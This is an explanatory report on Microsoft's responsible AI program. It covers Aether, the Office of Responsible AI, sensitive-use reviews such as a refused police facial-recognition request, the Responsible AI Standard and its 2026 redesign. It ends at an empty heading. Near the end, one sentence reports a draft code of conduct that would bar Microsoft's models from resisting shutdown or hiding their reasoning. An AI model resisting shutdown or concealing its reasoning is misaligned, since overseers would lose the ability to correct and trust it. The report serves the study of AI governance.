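# Microsoft's "The Building Blocks of Microsoft's Responsible AI Program" (January 2021)

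## What the January 2021 post says and where the program came from

Microsoft's responsible AI program is its internal system for governing how employees build and sell AI. It has central bodies that write rules and give advice, a network of employees who help product and sales teams follow those rules, mandatory training, engineering tools, and a review process for high-stakes uses. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, described the program in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, a company blog post published on 19 January 2021. Crampton is a lawyer by training. Before joining Microsoft, she worked on copyright, privacy and internet safety for firms in Australia and New Zealand, according to her speaker page at the ChIPs Network, an association for women in technology, law and policy.

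Crampton writes that customers and others regularly ask Microsoft how a company turns AI principles into practice, and the post is her answer. Many organizations had published such principles by then, and most agreed on values such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Crampton calls principles necessary but insufficient and describes four "building blocks" for acting on them: a governance structure, a set of rules, training, and tools and processes. She ends with Microsoft's three priorities for the years ahead, which were to continue rolling out its internal rules (the Responsible AI Standard), turn research into engineering tools, and build what she calls a culture of responsible AI.

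Crampton names facial recognition and large language models (systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can produce text themselves) as critical issues on which Microsoft is engaged, but says the post does not address them directly. The post mentions a California police department's facial recognition request, which Microsoft turned down, only to illustrate the review process. It makes no argument about what police should be allowed to do with the technology or about the dangers of language models.

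Most public information about the program comes from Microsoft's own publications or from people who worked with the company. The rest comes from a few journalists, analysts and academics.

### From Tay to the Office of Responsible AI

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Hostile users quickly got it to post racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes him as "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

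Accounts differ on how much of the later program grew out of this episode. Brian Green of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and Daniel Lim of the World Economic Forum trace Microsoft's AI principles directly to Tay in their article *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*. Crampton gave a slightly wider account at a Microsoft event in Brussels in early 2020. Nicholas McQuire, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, reports in *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum* that she described two failures as "instrumental" in shaping the company's policies: Tay, and the inability of Microsoft's facial recognition technology to recognize certain skin tones in 2018.

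Microsoft also began writing down AI principles in 2016, the year it released Tay. McQuire recalls that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, set out six goals for AI research that year. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft document from 2020, presents the later principles as an evolution of a set from 2016.

The Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI and ethics, dates from about the same time. Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president, and became its chair. Sources differ on whether it was founded in 2016 or 2017. The page *Aether Committee* on Horvitz's website says 2016 but calls 2017 the committee's first year. Microsoft gave 2016 in its 2020 document and 2017 on a later page about its responsible AI work, and McQuire also gives 2017. The dates would be consistent if the committee was founded late in 2016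 and 2017 was its first full year of work, but none of these sources confirms this.

Aether helped draft the six principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018 and published in a book, *The Future Computed*. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. According to McQuire, the technology industry had more than 30 similar sets of principles by early 2020, many of them too abstract to give customers practical guidance. He thought Microsoft stood out for its attention to implementation.

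In 2019 Aether helped form the Office of Responsible AI and handed it several of Aether's functions, including the review of sensitive uses, meaning uses of AI that could seriously harm people or their rights. Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, has headed the Office since July 2019, according to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* Microsoft introduced the Office publicly in January 2020. The change moved administration of the rules from an advisory committee under a research director to an office in the company's legal division.

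### The hub and the spokes

Crampton writes that Microsoft borrowed the program's structure, which she calls a hub-and-spoke model, from its earlier work on privacy, security and accessibility. Central bodies (the hub) set one standard for the whole company. Employees inside the engineering and sales teams (the spokes) help colleagues apply it and bring difficult questions back to the center. The arrangement addresses a common problem in large companies, where a central office cannot follow every product closely, but teams that know their products well soon end up with different rules if they make their own. In January 2021 the hub consisted of the Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI, and the Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE) group.

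Aether brings together people from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy across Microsoft, and commissions working groups on specific subjects. The 2020 document lists groups on sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explanations of AI reasoning, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practice. Some have built software as well as given advice. Aether has also run longer projects, including one in 2019 on ways to certify that media is authentic. That work led Microsoft to found Project Origin with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*.

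Formally, Aether can only advise senior leadership, the Office and product teams. But according to Horvitz's page, the committee's reviews of sensitive uses have led Microsoft to decline or limit specific customer engagements. Every member that Microsoft describes comes from inside the company. Salesforce also gave its ethics council a purely advisory role, but invited outside experts to join and paid them for their time, according to a case study in the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022).

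The Office of Responsible AI has more direct authority than Aether. Microsoft lists four functions for it: setting company-wide rules and defining who is responsible for what; preparing employees, customers and partners to follow responsible AI practices; reviewing sensitive uses; and helping to shape laws and standards outside Microsoft. Crampton described her office to ITPro as the "governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. In practice, a product team can consult Aether on a hard technical question, but the Office sets the team's obligations.

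RAISE's job was to build systems and tools that engineering groups could use to carry out the program's processes. It is the least documented of the three. Crampton does not name its members or describe any power to approve or stop a product. Microsoft's 2020 document mentions only Aether and the Office, and the company's later, undated online training material on AI governance also omits RAISE.

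The spokes include the Responsible AI Champs, whom company leaders appoint from engineering and sales teams. According to the training material, they do this work on top of a full-time job. Champs explain the principles to colleagues, help teams follow the prescribed practices, warn leaders about unintended harms, and escalate sensitive uses. Microsoft wants them to concentrate on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". Neither text gives them a veto, so a Champ who thinks a product is unsafe can argue and escalate, but someone else decides. A Champ's influence therefore depends heavily on how much time their manager allows for the role and how seriously the team takes their advice. Microsoft gives no figures on either point.

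According to the training material, the Senior Leadership Team, made up of the company's top executives, sets the AI principles and makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters. Crampton's description of the hub doesn't mention this team. The training material is later than the post, but the practice seems to be older. According to Horvitz's page, when Aether still ran the review of sensitive uses, it took cases that raised new questions to the same executives, often with several options and an assessment of the tradeoffs. The hardest decisions have thus rested with people who are also responsible for Microsoft's commercial results, which gives a refusal real force inside the company but leaves the program without a final judge who is independent of the business.

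In its training, Microsoft tells all employees to learn the principles in general terms, report sensitive uses, and contact their Champ when they need guidance. The company made this training compulsory partly because a review can only examine cases that somebody reports.

### Training and the "paved road"

More than 145,000 employees took a mandatory course, Introduction to Responsible AI, in 2020. It covered the principles, the Responsible AI Standard and the process for sensitive uses. Green and Lim put Microsoft's whole workforce at "more than 145,000", so the course must have reached nearly everyone. Crampton offers no evidence on what employees remembered or whether they reported more cases afterwards.

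A smaller, more in-depth workshop, Envision AI, prepared people to write the impact assessment that the Standard required. In this document, a team sets out whom an AI system may affect and how. The Office developed the workshop with the team behind Project Tokyo, a Microsoft effort to design a personal AI agent. Participants worked through real situations the Tokyo team had faced, practiced with tools for thinking about a technology's effects on a broad range of people, and then applied the method to an assessment of their own. Crampton wanted teams to begin by asking basic questions, including "Why are we building this AI system?" and whether the underlying technology was ready for the job. In January 2021, Microsoft was extending the workshop to more of its teams and to groups outside the company.

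Crampton calls the engineering side a "paved road", meaning tools, patterns and practices that would let teams meet the requirements in the course of their normal work. She attributes the idea to Microsoft's experience with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, from which the company learned that thousands of people need engineered systems to follow a new obligation. The paved road starts from AzureML, Microsoft's cloud service for building machine learning models, and uses two open-source tools already integrated into it. Fairlearn helps data scientists assess and improve a model's fairness, and InterpretML helps them explain a model's behavior.

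In January 2021 this was mostly a plan, since Crampton writes that Microsoft was "embarking" on it. She concedes that tools cannot do the human thinking needed to design an AI system, but argues that they free engineers to work on new problems. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because AzureML customers would get the same tools. McQuire, who generally admired the program, observed that a cynic could see it as a way of bringing business to Azure. The tools could do that and still help find biased models.

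### Two early outside assessments

Jessica Cussins Newman examined Aether in *Decision Points in AI Governance*, a white paper that the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, some months before Crampton's post. Newman studied how organizations put AI principles into practice through three cases: Aether, the staged release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes the question behind the Aether case as whether a company's ethics board can affect what its engineers do.

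By this account, Aether had seven working groups and ran a service called Ask AETHER, where employees in any department could raise concerns about AI. The committee sent senior management written reports on these concerns. Newman welcomed both the channel for employees and the involvement of executives.

In 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Department of Defense's cloud computing system, and critics questioned what influence Aether had. Microsoft answered that its AI principles did not rule out working with the military, so long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether published no objection, although its members apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the committee changed anything, and Wright reports the conclusion that Aether's true impact "is still to be seen". The institute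 that published the digest had its own connection to Microsoft, though this does not seem to have softened the verdict. Its founder, Abhishek Gupta, was a machine learning engineer at the company and sat on a responsible AI board there, as Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues (2020) disclose in *The State of AI Ethics October 2020*.

The second assessment was much more favorable. On 25 February 2021, five weeks after Crampton's post, the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center published *Responsible Use of Technology*, a white paper on Microsoft. Green and Lim write that the project examined how the company's culture had developed, the tools and processes it had created, and how well these worked. They compared the program with a list of best practices that the Markkula Center had published in 2018 and found that Microsoft had implemented, or begun to implement, most of them. They also credit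 the program with visible effects on products, such as an emphasis on meaningful consent in the company's speech technology.

Microsoft had close ties to this study. It was an early stakeholder in the Forum's Responsible Use of Technology project and one of the companies that helped create it, according to Salesforce, which did much to start the project and paid two full-time staff to lead it. Microsoft also hosted a workshop for the project's members on its own approach. Lim, who led the project in its second year while on secondment from Salesforce, said the group began the case studies "to highlight organizations that were doing something substantive". The Markkula Center announced the paper under the headline *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech* (2021). In its later study of Salesforce, the Forum wrote that Microsoft and IBM "have participated" in the series,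 which it described as a public presentation of companies' ethics efforts. It added that it did not mean to present the companies as paragons, since each had started from a misstep.

The white paper is best read as a cooperative case study. The Forum and the Markkula Center wanted to collect lessons that other companies could copy, a reasonable aim that gave them little reason to look for failures. In their article, Green and Lim report no measurements of harm that the program prevented and no case in which it failed. The comparison with the 2018 list shows that Microsoft had adopted or begun to adopt recommended practices, but it doesn't show how well they worked.

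Green and Lim add one detail about incentives that Crampton's post lacks. Microsoft's Cognition team, which works on products using computer vision, augmented and virtual reality, and AI, made responsible AI part of its performance reviews. At twice-yearly meetings to set goals and evaluate results, employees and their managers agreed on a shared goal of implementing responsible AI and adapted it to each person's role. This gave employees a stronger incentive to follow the principles than a training course or a Champ's advice. Green and Lim write that Microsoft was extending the practice to other teams in early 2021, but they do not report how managers scored the goal or what happened to employees who missed it.

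## The police request for facial recognition and the review of sensitive uses

The main example in Crampton's post is a request from a local police department in California to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body-worn and dashboard cameras during patrols. Microsoft put the request through its sensitive-uses review, judged this use premature, and turned the deal down. Crampton covers the case in a few sentences and refers to public remarks by Brad Smith.

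### Smith's account of the refusal

Smith described the case on 16 April 2019 at a Stanford University conference. According to Claims Journal (2019), the agency wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than others, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men. Smith said the company told the agency that "this technology is not your answer". A Microsoft spokesman declined to name the agency, so the public account comes from Microsoft.

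Smith mentioned two other decisions in the same talk. Microsoft had refused to put facial recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political liberty, classed as not free. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. But Microsoft had agreed to supply an American prison. In a radio interview a month later, WMUK's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Discusses The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith said Microsoft agreed because the prison held relatively few people, so the company could be confident of identifying them correctly, and because knowing who was where would help keep prisoners safe.

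The number of people matters because every extra face in a database is another chance of a false match. If the software matches two different people's faces with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of *N* faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If, for illustration, *p* is one in a million, an innocent driver compared with 100,000 suspects has an almost 10% chance of a false match, while a face compared with 2,000 prisoners has a chance of about 0.2%. If *p* were ten times higher for a group that was rare in the training pictures, the innocent driver's chance would rise to about 63%. Smith's two decisions are consistent on this point. His argument for the prison is based on accuracy and safety, though, and in the interview he did not discuss whether prisoners, who cannot avoid the cameras, had any say.

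Crampton writes that Microsoft drew a "red line" for the California use as early as 2018. That line did not rule out other police work. Claims Journal reports that in December 2018 the company promised to be open about the shortcomings of its facial recognition but did not rule out sales to police. The general ban came on 11 June 2020, when Smith said Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reports that IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions earlier that week. Smith's condition matches the view, which Crampton attributes to the review, that society needed to debate facial recognition and pass laws on it. The timing suggests that competitors' decisions also influenced the ban.

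### What counts as a sensitive use

Three criteria decide whether a project needs a review, and meeting any one of them is enough. The page *Aether Committee* gives the fullest wording. A proposed product or service is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of:

- causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual;
- harming someone's legal position or life opportunities, which covers matters such as immigration status and rights in the criminal justice system, as well as access to credit, education, jobs, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare;
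- restricting or undermining human rights, including privacy, freedom of movement, freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

The traffic-stop request plainly meets the second and third criteria, since a false match could lead to an arrest.

Horvitz's page describes the definition as remarkably stable since Aether first proposed it, but the threshold has changed in at least one version. According to the first edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), employees must report a project if its "reasonably foreseeable" use or misuse could have one of these effects. This wording covers more projects than a test of significant probability, because a misuse can be foreseeable but unlikely.

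A Microsoft representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when a project meets one of the criteria for a sensitive use, a governance team reviews whether the company can go ahead, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sensitive uses are therefore not forbidden outright. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) defines separate terms for other situations. "Restricted uses" are those on which the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits. "Unsupported uses" are foreseeable ones for which a team did not design or test its system, or which Microsoft advises customers to avoid.

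### The path of a case

Microsoft's training module for other organizations, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, follows one request through the whole process. An unnamed law enforcement agency asked for a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

The process starts when an employee, often a seller dealing with the customer, notices that a project meets one of the criteria and reports it through a central online tool, which sends the report to the local Responsible AI Champ. In this case, an employee reported all three uses.

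The Champ then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, works through a guided assessment of the effects on individuals and society, and looks for earlier decisions on similar cases. A good precedent can settle the case at this stage. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to a panel of experts, which in the module is the Aether Committee's Sensitive Uses Working Group. All three law enforcement uses went to this group.

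The group can refer a difficult case to the full Aether Committee, and the hardest cases go on to the Senior Leadership Team. The module doesn't describe either body taking part in the law enforcement case. The working group ruled on each use separately and decided that Microsoft would not support identifying "persons of interest" at traffic stops, because neither the technology nor the institutions around it were mature enough to limit the harm when the software made mistakes.

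The two prison uses went ahead as a proof of concept, a trial to test whether the idea works. Microsoft required safeguards to keep humans in appropriate control of the system. The customer had to exchange feedback with Microsoft, train the staff who would use the system, and come back to Microsoft before extending it to anything else. The demand for human control follows Microsoft's principles for facial recognition, which commit the company to encouraging such control wherever the technology may affect people in consequential ways. The module does not report how accurate the trial was, whether the customer kept to Microsoft's conditions, or whether a full deployment followed.

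### Whether the two police cases are the same

The module's traffic-stop request closely resembles the California one. Both involve scanning drivers, and Microsoft called both premature and worried that police would wrongly detain women and members of minorities. Smith also mentioned a prison in the same talk, but he presented it and the California agency as separate customers, whereas in the module a single agency asks for both uses. The module also doesn't name a state or mention body cameras.

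The dates don't fit either. Microsoft had refused the California request by April 2019. In the module, a Champ handles the case with the Office of Responsible AI, but Crampton took charge of the Office only in July 2019, and Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the Champions program to 2020. Either the module describes a later case, or Microsoft retold the California case using a procedure it adopted afterward. No available source shows which is true, so it is safer to treat the California request and the module's example as separate cases.

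The accounts also end differently. Crampton writes that Microsoft turned the California deal down. In the module, the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario" after Microsoft explained its concerns. The practical difference is small, because the working group had already decided against supporting the use. But it matters to anyone counting refusals, because when a customer drops a request after hearing Microsoft's objections, the company could record a refusal, a withdrawal, or a change in the project's scope.

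### From Aether to the Office

An Aether working group proposed the review criteria in 2017. Aether then set up a process in which a special committee examined sensitive projects before deployment and could hold them back. The committee compared each new case with its earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team and the company. The Office took over this process in 2019.

This explains why Crampton dates a red line to 2018 but counts reviews only from July 2019. It also means that Microsoft's published count of reviews does not include its best-known refusal. None of these accounts gives the number of cases Aether handled in its first two years.

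The expert panel has changed too. By 2024 a Sensitive Uses Panel, with members from research, policy and engineering, was advising on the highest-impact cases. The team that runs the reviews now includes people with backgrounds in cybersecurity, international relations, social science and law, among other fields. The team's decisions also seem to carry more weight. The training module describes the result of a review mostly as advice to the project team, while the 2025 report describes requirements that often go beyond those of the Responsible AI Standard.

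### The caseload

Crampton reported more than 200 reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, with an increase from March 2020 as customers looked for ways to use AI against Covid-19. Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists over 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. By the end of June 2026, the total had passed 1,900, with more than 450 submitted in the previous twelve months, according to the 2026 report.

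| Period | Cases | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to mid-January 2021 | over 200 | about 11 |
| Mid-January 2021 to December 2022 | about 400 | about 17 |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | about 550 | about 31 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | about 38 |

The second and fourth rows are estimates, made by subtracting one rounded minimum from another and assuming that the 2024 report's total runs to the end of 2023. Even so, the monthly rate has more than tripled since the first period. Microsoft's AI business grew greatly over the same years, so the rise could reflect more sensitive projects, employees who are better at reporting them, or both.

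The kinds of cases have also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or other forms of autonomy, including "computer use agents", which operate software on a person's behalf. Nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers, the same kind of work as the police request.

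Microsoft does not say how many projects it has refused when it describes the program in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports. It repeats that it has declined some projects, and a paper it published in 2023 used the California police request as an example again, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Without a count, an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft refuses one case in ten or one in five hundred. A low refusal rate would not prove that the review is weak, since teams may drop hopeless ideas before submitting them. But figures on how many projects Microsoft approved, changed or stopped would be far more informative than the number of submissions.

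The case studies Microsoft chose for its 2024 and 2025 reports all ended in a product. Reviewers of Copilot Voice, which lets people talk with Microsoft's chatbot, considered the risk that it might imitate a real person's voice. The product team added a mechanism that blocks speech too different from the voices on offer. Reviewers of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, worried about drafts that did not match the radiologist's findings. The team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.

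By the end of Smart Impression's public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a good result, but the high acceptance rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that radiologists weren't checking them carefully. Reviewers of health projects look for ways to prevent such overreliance on AI. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often radiologists caught the drafts that were wrong.

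### What else came out of the reviews

Crampton writes that Microsoft learned from individual cases to look closely at the risks of each use, to test systems in real conditions as well as in the lab, and to tell customers more about what they were buying. The last lesson led to Transparency Notes, which explain what an AI service is for, what it can do and where it fails. Microsoft meant them to fill the gap between marketing and technical documentation. The first covered the Face API, which lets customers add face recognition to their own software. Microsoft had issued 40 notes by its 2025 report, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*.

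In 2026 Microsoft began using new templates for this kind of document, and since January it has published 20 "application and platform cards". These also describe a product's safety components and what customers should do to use it responsibly. Notes and cards help customers who follow them, but they don't prevent a customer from using the product carelessly.

Microsoft put firmer limits on some products in June 2022. Customers who wanted its facial recognition now had to apply for access and explain their plans, according to Current Analysis' *Microsoft Updates Its Responsible AI Standard And Adjusts Its Portfolio* (2022). The same rule applied to Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from recordings of a real person. Microsoft also required the speaker's consent and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. To reduce stereotyping and discrimination, it stopped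 selling emotion recognition, according to the World Economic Forum's *Microsoft To Discontinue Face Analysis Tools*.

Sarah Bird, a product manager for Microsoft's Azure AI, presented the changes to facial recognition as part of bringing products into line with version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, and did not credit a particular review. The approach still resembles a review, because Microsoft uses an application form to ask every customer in advance what a reviewer would ask about a single deal. This is quicker than a full review and covers more customers, but it depends on applicants describing their plans honestly. Microsoft later applied the same policy, which it calls Limited Access, to its Azure service for OpenAI's models.

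The newest offshoot is the Emerging Technologies program, whose staff study new AI capabilities before Microsoft has formal rules for them. They give product teams early guidance on subjects such as computer use agents and chatbots that remember past conversations, and that guidance can later become part of the Standard. Microsoft's 2026 report dates the program to 2025, but the team was already drafting guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024. Reviewing individual cases tends to be slow with new technology because the first team to submit a project has no precedent to follow, and early guidance gives that team a starting point.

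### How the review compares with other boards

Some independent research has examined reviews of this kind, though not Microsoft's. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023. The participants worked with AI or data science at companies, government agencies, nonprofits and universities, and were chosen for hands-on experience over executives and marketing staff. Eight of the 17 worked at organizations with a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in healthcare, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company.

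Five of the eight boards, all in healthcare or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead, but the technology company's board could not. Microsoft's review is closer to those five, since it has stopped projects and can impose requirements. It also has two of the features that participants most often linked to success. Ten participants named integration with an organization's existing oversight, and six named support from its leaders.

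The same study gives reasons for caution. Thirteen of the 17 participants described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said colleagues saw governance as a burden because it slowed development. The Microsoft executives who make the final decision face this tension directly. One participant also said volunteer reviewers were often late because the board came second to their main job, which could also happen to Champs.

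Almost all the participants struggled to say what success would look like. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, and one measured success by the absence of public failures. Microsoft's published figures have the same weakness, because a count of submissions does not measure the harm that reviews prevent. Hadley and her colleagues still concluded that review boards were among the more effective forms of internal governance. That conclusion rests on practitioners' accounts and a sample of only eight boards, so the study cannot show how much harm such boards prevent.

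## The Responsible AI Standard from its 2019 pilot to its 2026 redesign

The Responsible AI Standard sets general rules for the AI systems that Microsoft builds, while the sensitive-uses review deals with individual cases. The company published version 1 of the standard internally in autumn 2019 and piloted it in 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams.

In her 2021 post, Crampton reports that teams in the pilot appreciated the examples of how problems with AI can arise, but sometimes struggled with the Standard's open-ended considerations and asked for more concrete requirements and criteria. They also wanted more templates and tools, and a closer fit with the way they already developed software. Crampton does not say how many of the twelve groups had these difficulties.

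### From the preview to the published rules

By January 2021, Microsoft was previewing version 2 with its employees. In the new design, each AI principle would have goals, each goal would have mandatory requirements, and each requirement would come with implementation methods. Microsoft would collect these tools, patterns and practices from inside and outside the company and refine them over time. Crampton argued that goals would appeal to engineers' problem-solving instincts and help them understand the reasons for the requirements.

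Microsoft released version 2 to the public in June 2022, about 17 months after the preview (Microsoft, 2022). According to a Microsoft reference guide, a core group of more than 30 people wrote it, including research scientists, lawyers and designers. The top three levels follow the preview closely. The principle of accountability, for example, has five goals: impact assessment, oversight of significant adverse impacts, fitness for purpose, data governance, and human oversight. Each goal has a numbered list of requirements.

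The fourth level falls well short of Crampton's promise that Microsoft would develop methods for every requirement. When it released the Standard, Microsoft (2022) wrote more cautiously that the Standard linked "available tools and practices" to specific requirements. The published text recommends methods for only two of the seven requirements on human oversight and none of the five on data governance. Employees may have had more tools than the public edition lists, but the "multi-year effort" Crampton predicted was clearly unfinished.

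### One goal, step by step

Every AI system needs an impact assessment. The team completes it early, typically while defining the product, using a template that Microsoft (2022) also released to the public. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The template's questions show whether a project is a sensitive use that the team must report to the Office of Responsible AI. The template also collects information needed for other goals, such as who will oversee the system and what data it needs.

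The first fairness goal, "quality of service", shows how the rest of the Standard works. It requires a system to work similarly well for different demographic groups. A team building facial recognition software, for example, would have to:

1. identify the groups at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors such as age and sex, and record them in the impact assessment;
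2. check whether its data represents those groups, and collect more data to close any gaps;
3. choose how to measure performance, and set targets for the lowest acceptable result in any group and the largest acceptable difference between groups;
4. test the system, then reconsider its design and training data to improve weak results and narrow the differences;
5. document any justifiable reasons for the differences that remain, such as low image resolution;
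6. tell customers which groups the system may serve less well.

Suppose the team sets a minimum accuracy of 95% and a maximum difference of two percentage points. In testing, the software correctly identifies 98% of people in one group but only 93% in another, so it misses both targets. The team must then try to improve it. But this goal does not forbid a release if the problem persists, as long as the team has documented it and informed customers.

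The team also chooses the targets itself, and can express the difference between groups in absolute or relative terms. For example, error rates of 0.1% and 0.8% are less than one percentage point apart, but the second is eight times the first.

The human oversight goal has a similar structure. A team that misses its own release criteria must consult the reviewers named in its impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. Version 2 gave the pilot teams the concrete procedure they had asked for, but largely let them set the required level of performance. This is reasonable because no single error rate would suit both a dictation tool and a medical device. But a team with a deadline could choose easy targets, so it matters a lot how closely the reviewers examine those targets.

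### Additions for generative AI and frontier models

Version 2 suits systems with a clear purpose, because it requires a team to show that the system is a valid solution to the problem for each intended use. This is much harder to show for a general-purpose language model, which people can use for almost anything. In its 2026 report, Microsoft acknowledges that traditional risk assessment often focused on a single model, its training data and a defined use.

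The company first dealt with this by adding to the Standard. In 2023 it formalized requirements for generative AI. In 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on agents, persistent memory, and systems that combine text, images and sound.

In February 2025 Microsoft also published its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy for its most capable models. The policy grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. The first version tracked three dangerous capabilities: helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out major cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work autonomously.

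Microsoft's revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes testing in two stages. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and advanced software engineering, at four points between pre-training and deployment, and at least every six months. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because an easier test would not show further progress.

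A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. Testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) or connecting it to tools, and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model poses a medium weapons risk if it gives some help to an expert developing a known threat. The risk is high if the model gives that expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help with a known one. Microsoft may deploy a model with appropriate safeguards if its risks are rated low or medium. It must reduce a high or critical risk to medium or low, and promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

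The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes that model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

### The 2026 redesign

On 2 September 2026, Microsoft announced that it had "re-engineered" the Standard, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*. According to Microsoft, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

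The new Standard has one chapter for developers and one for deployers. The developer chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers, and treats models, platform services (on which customers build their own AI products) and finished applications separately. Agents have no category of their own because Microsoft expects agentic features to appear in all three. The deployer chapter, the first in the Standard's history, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft deploys for its own staff or for people outside the company.

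Each category has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for additional safeguards. Scenario requirements also apply in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, and emotionally sensitive conversations. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users and discusses personal matters with them would have to meet both the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. The policy requires techniques to prevent humanlike behavior, limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and stronger protection for young people.

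This structure lets Microsoft add rules for a new technology without rewriting the whole Standard. According to a Microsoft summary, the redesign also absorbs several policies that used to be separate. The Frontier Governance Framework remains its own document, but Microsoft wrote the scenario requirements so that teams following them also meet the Framework's expectations.

The disadvantage is that teams now have to work out which rules apply to them. For generative AI releases, employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated system sends them the relevant requirements. A wrong answer could leave a risky product with too few requirements, and Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

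Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text of the redesigned Standard. Its report describes the new structure, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post that announced the report, summarizes it without mentioning a public edition. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of changes to company policies, shows that Microsoft added the report and the blog post to its responsible AI page on 2 September, but lists no new Standard. This is weak evidence, since Microsoft could have posted the text elsewhere. Without the full text, outsiders cannot check, for example, whether teams still set their own fairness targets.

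Microsoft has been more open about a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Its Microsoft AI division, which builds them, began a public consultation on the draft on 14 September 2026, under the title *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The draft would bar the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It is 37 pages long and intended to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

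The code describes how models should behave, while the Standard sets out what employees should do when they build or deploy AI. The two could work together, for example if the Standard required teams to test whether a model follows the code. Microsoft's account of the redesign, published twelve days earlier, does not mention the code, so the code's formal place in the program is unclear.

### Evidence that teams follow the rules

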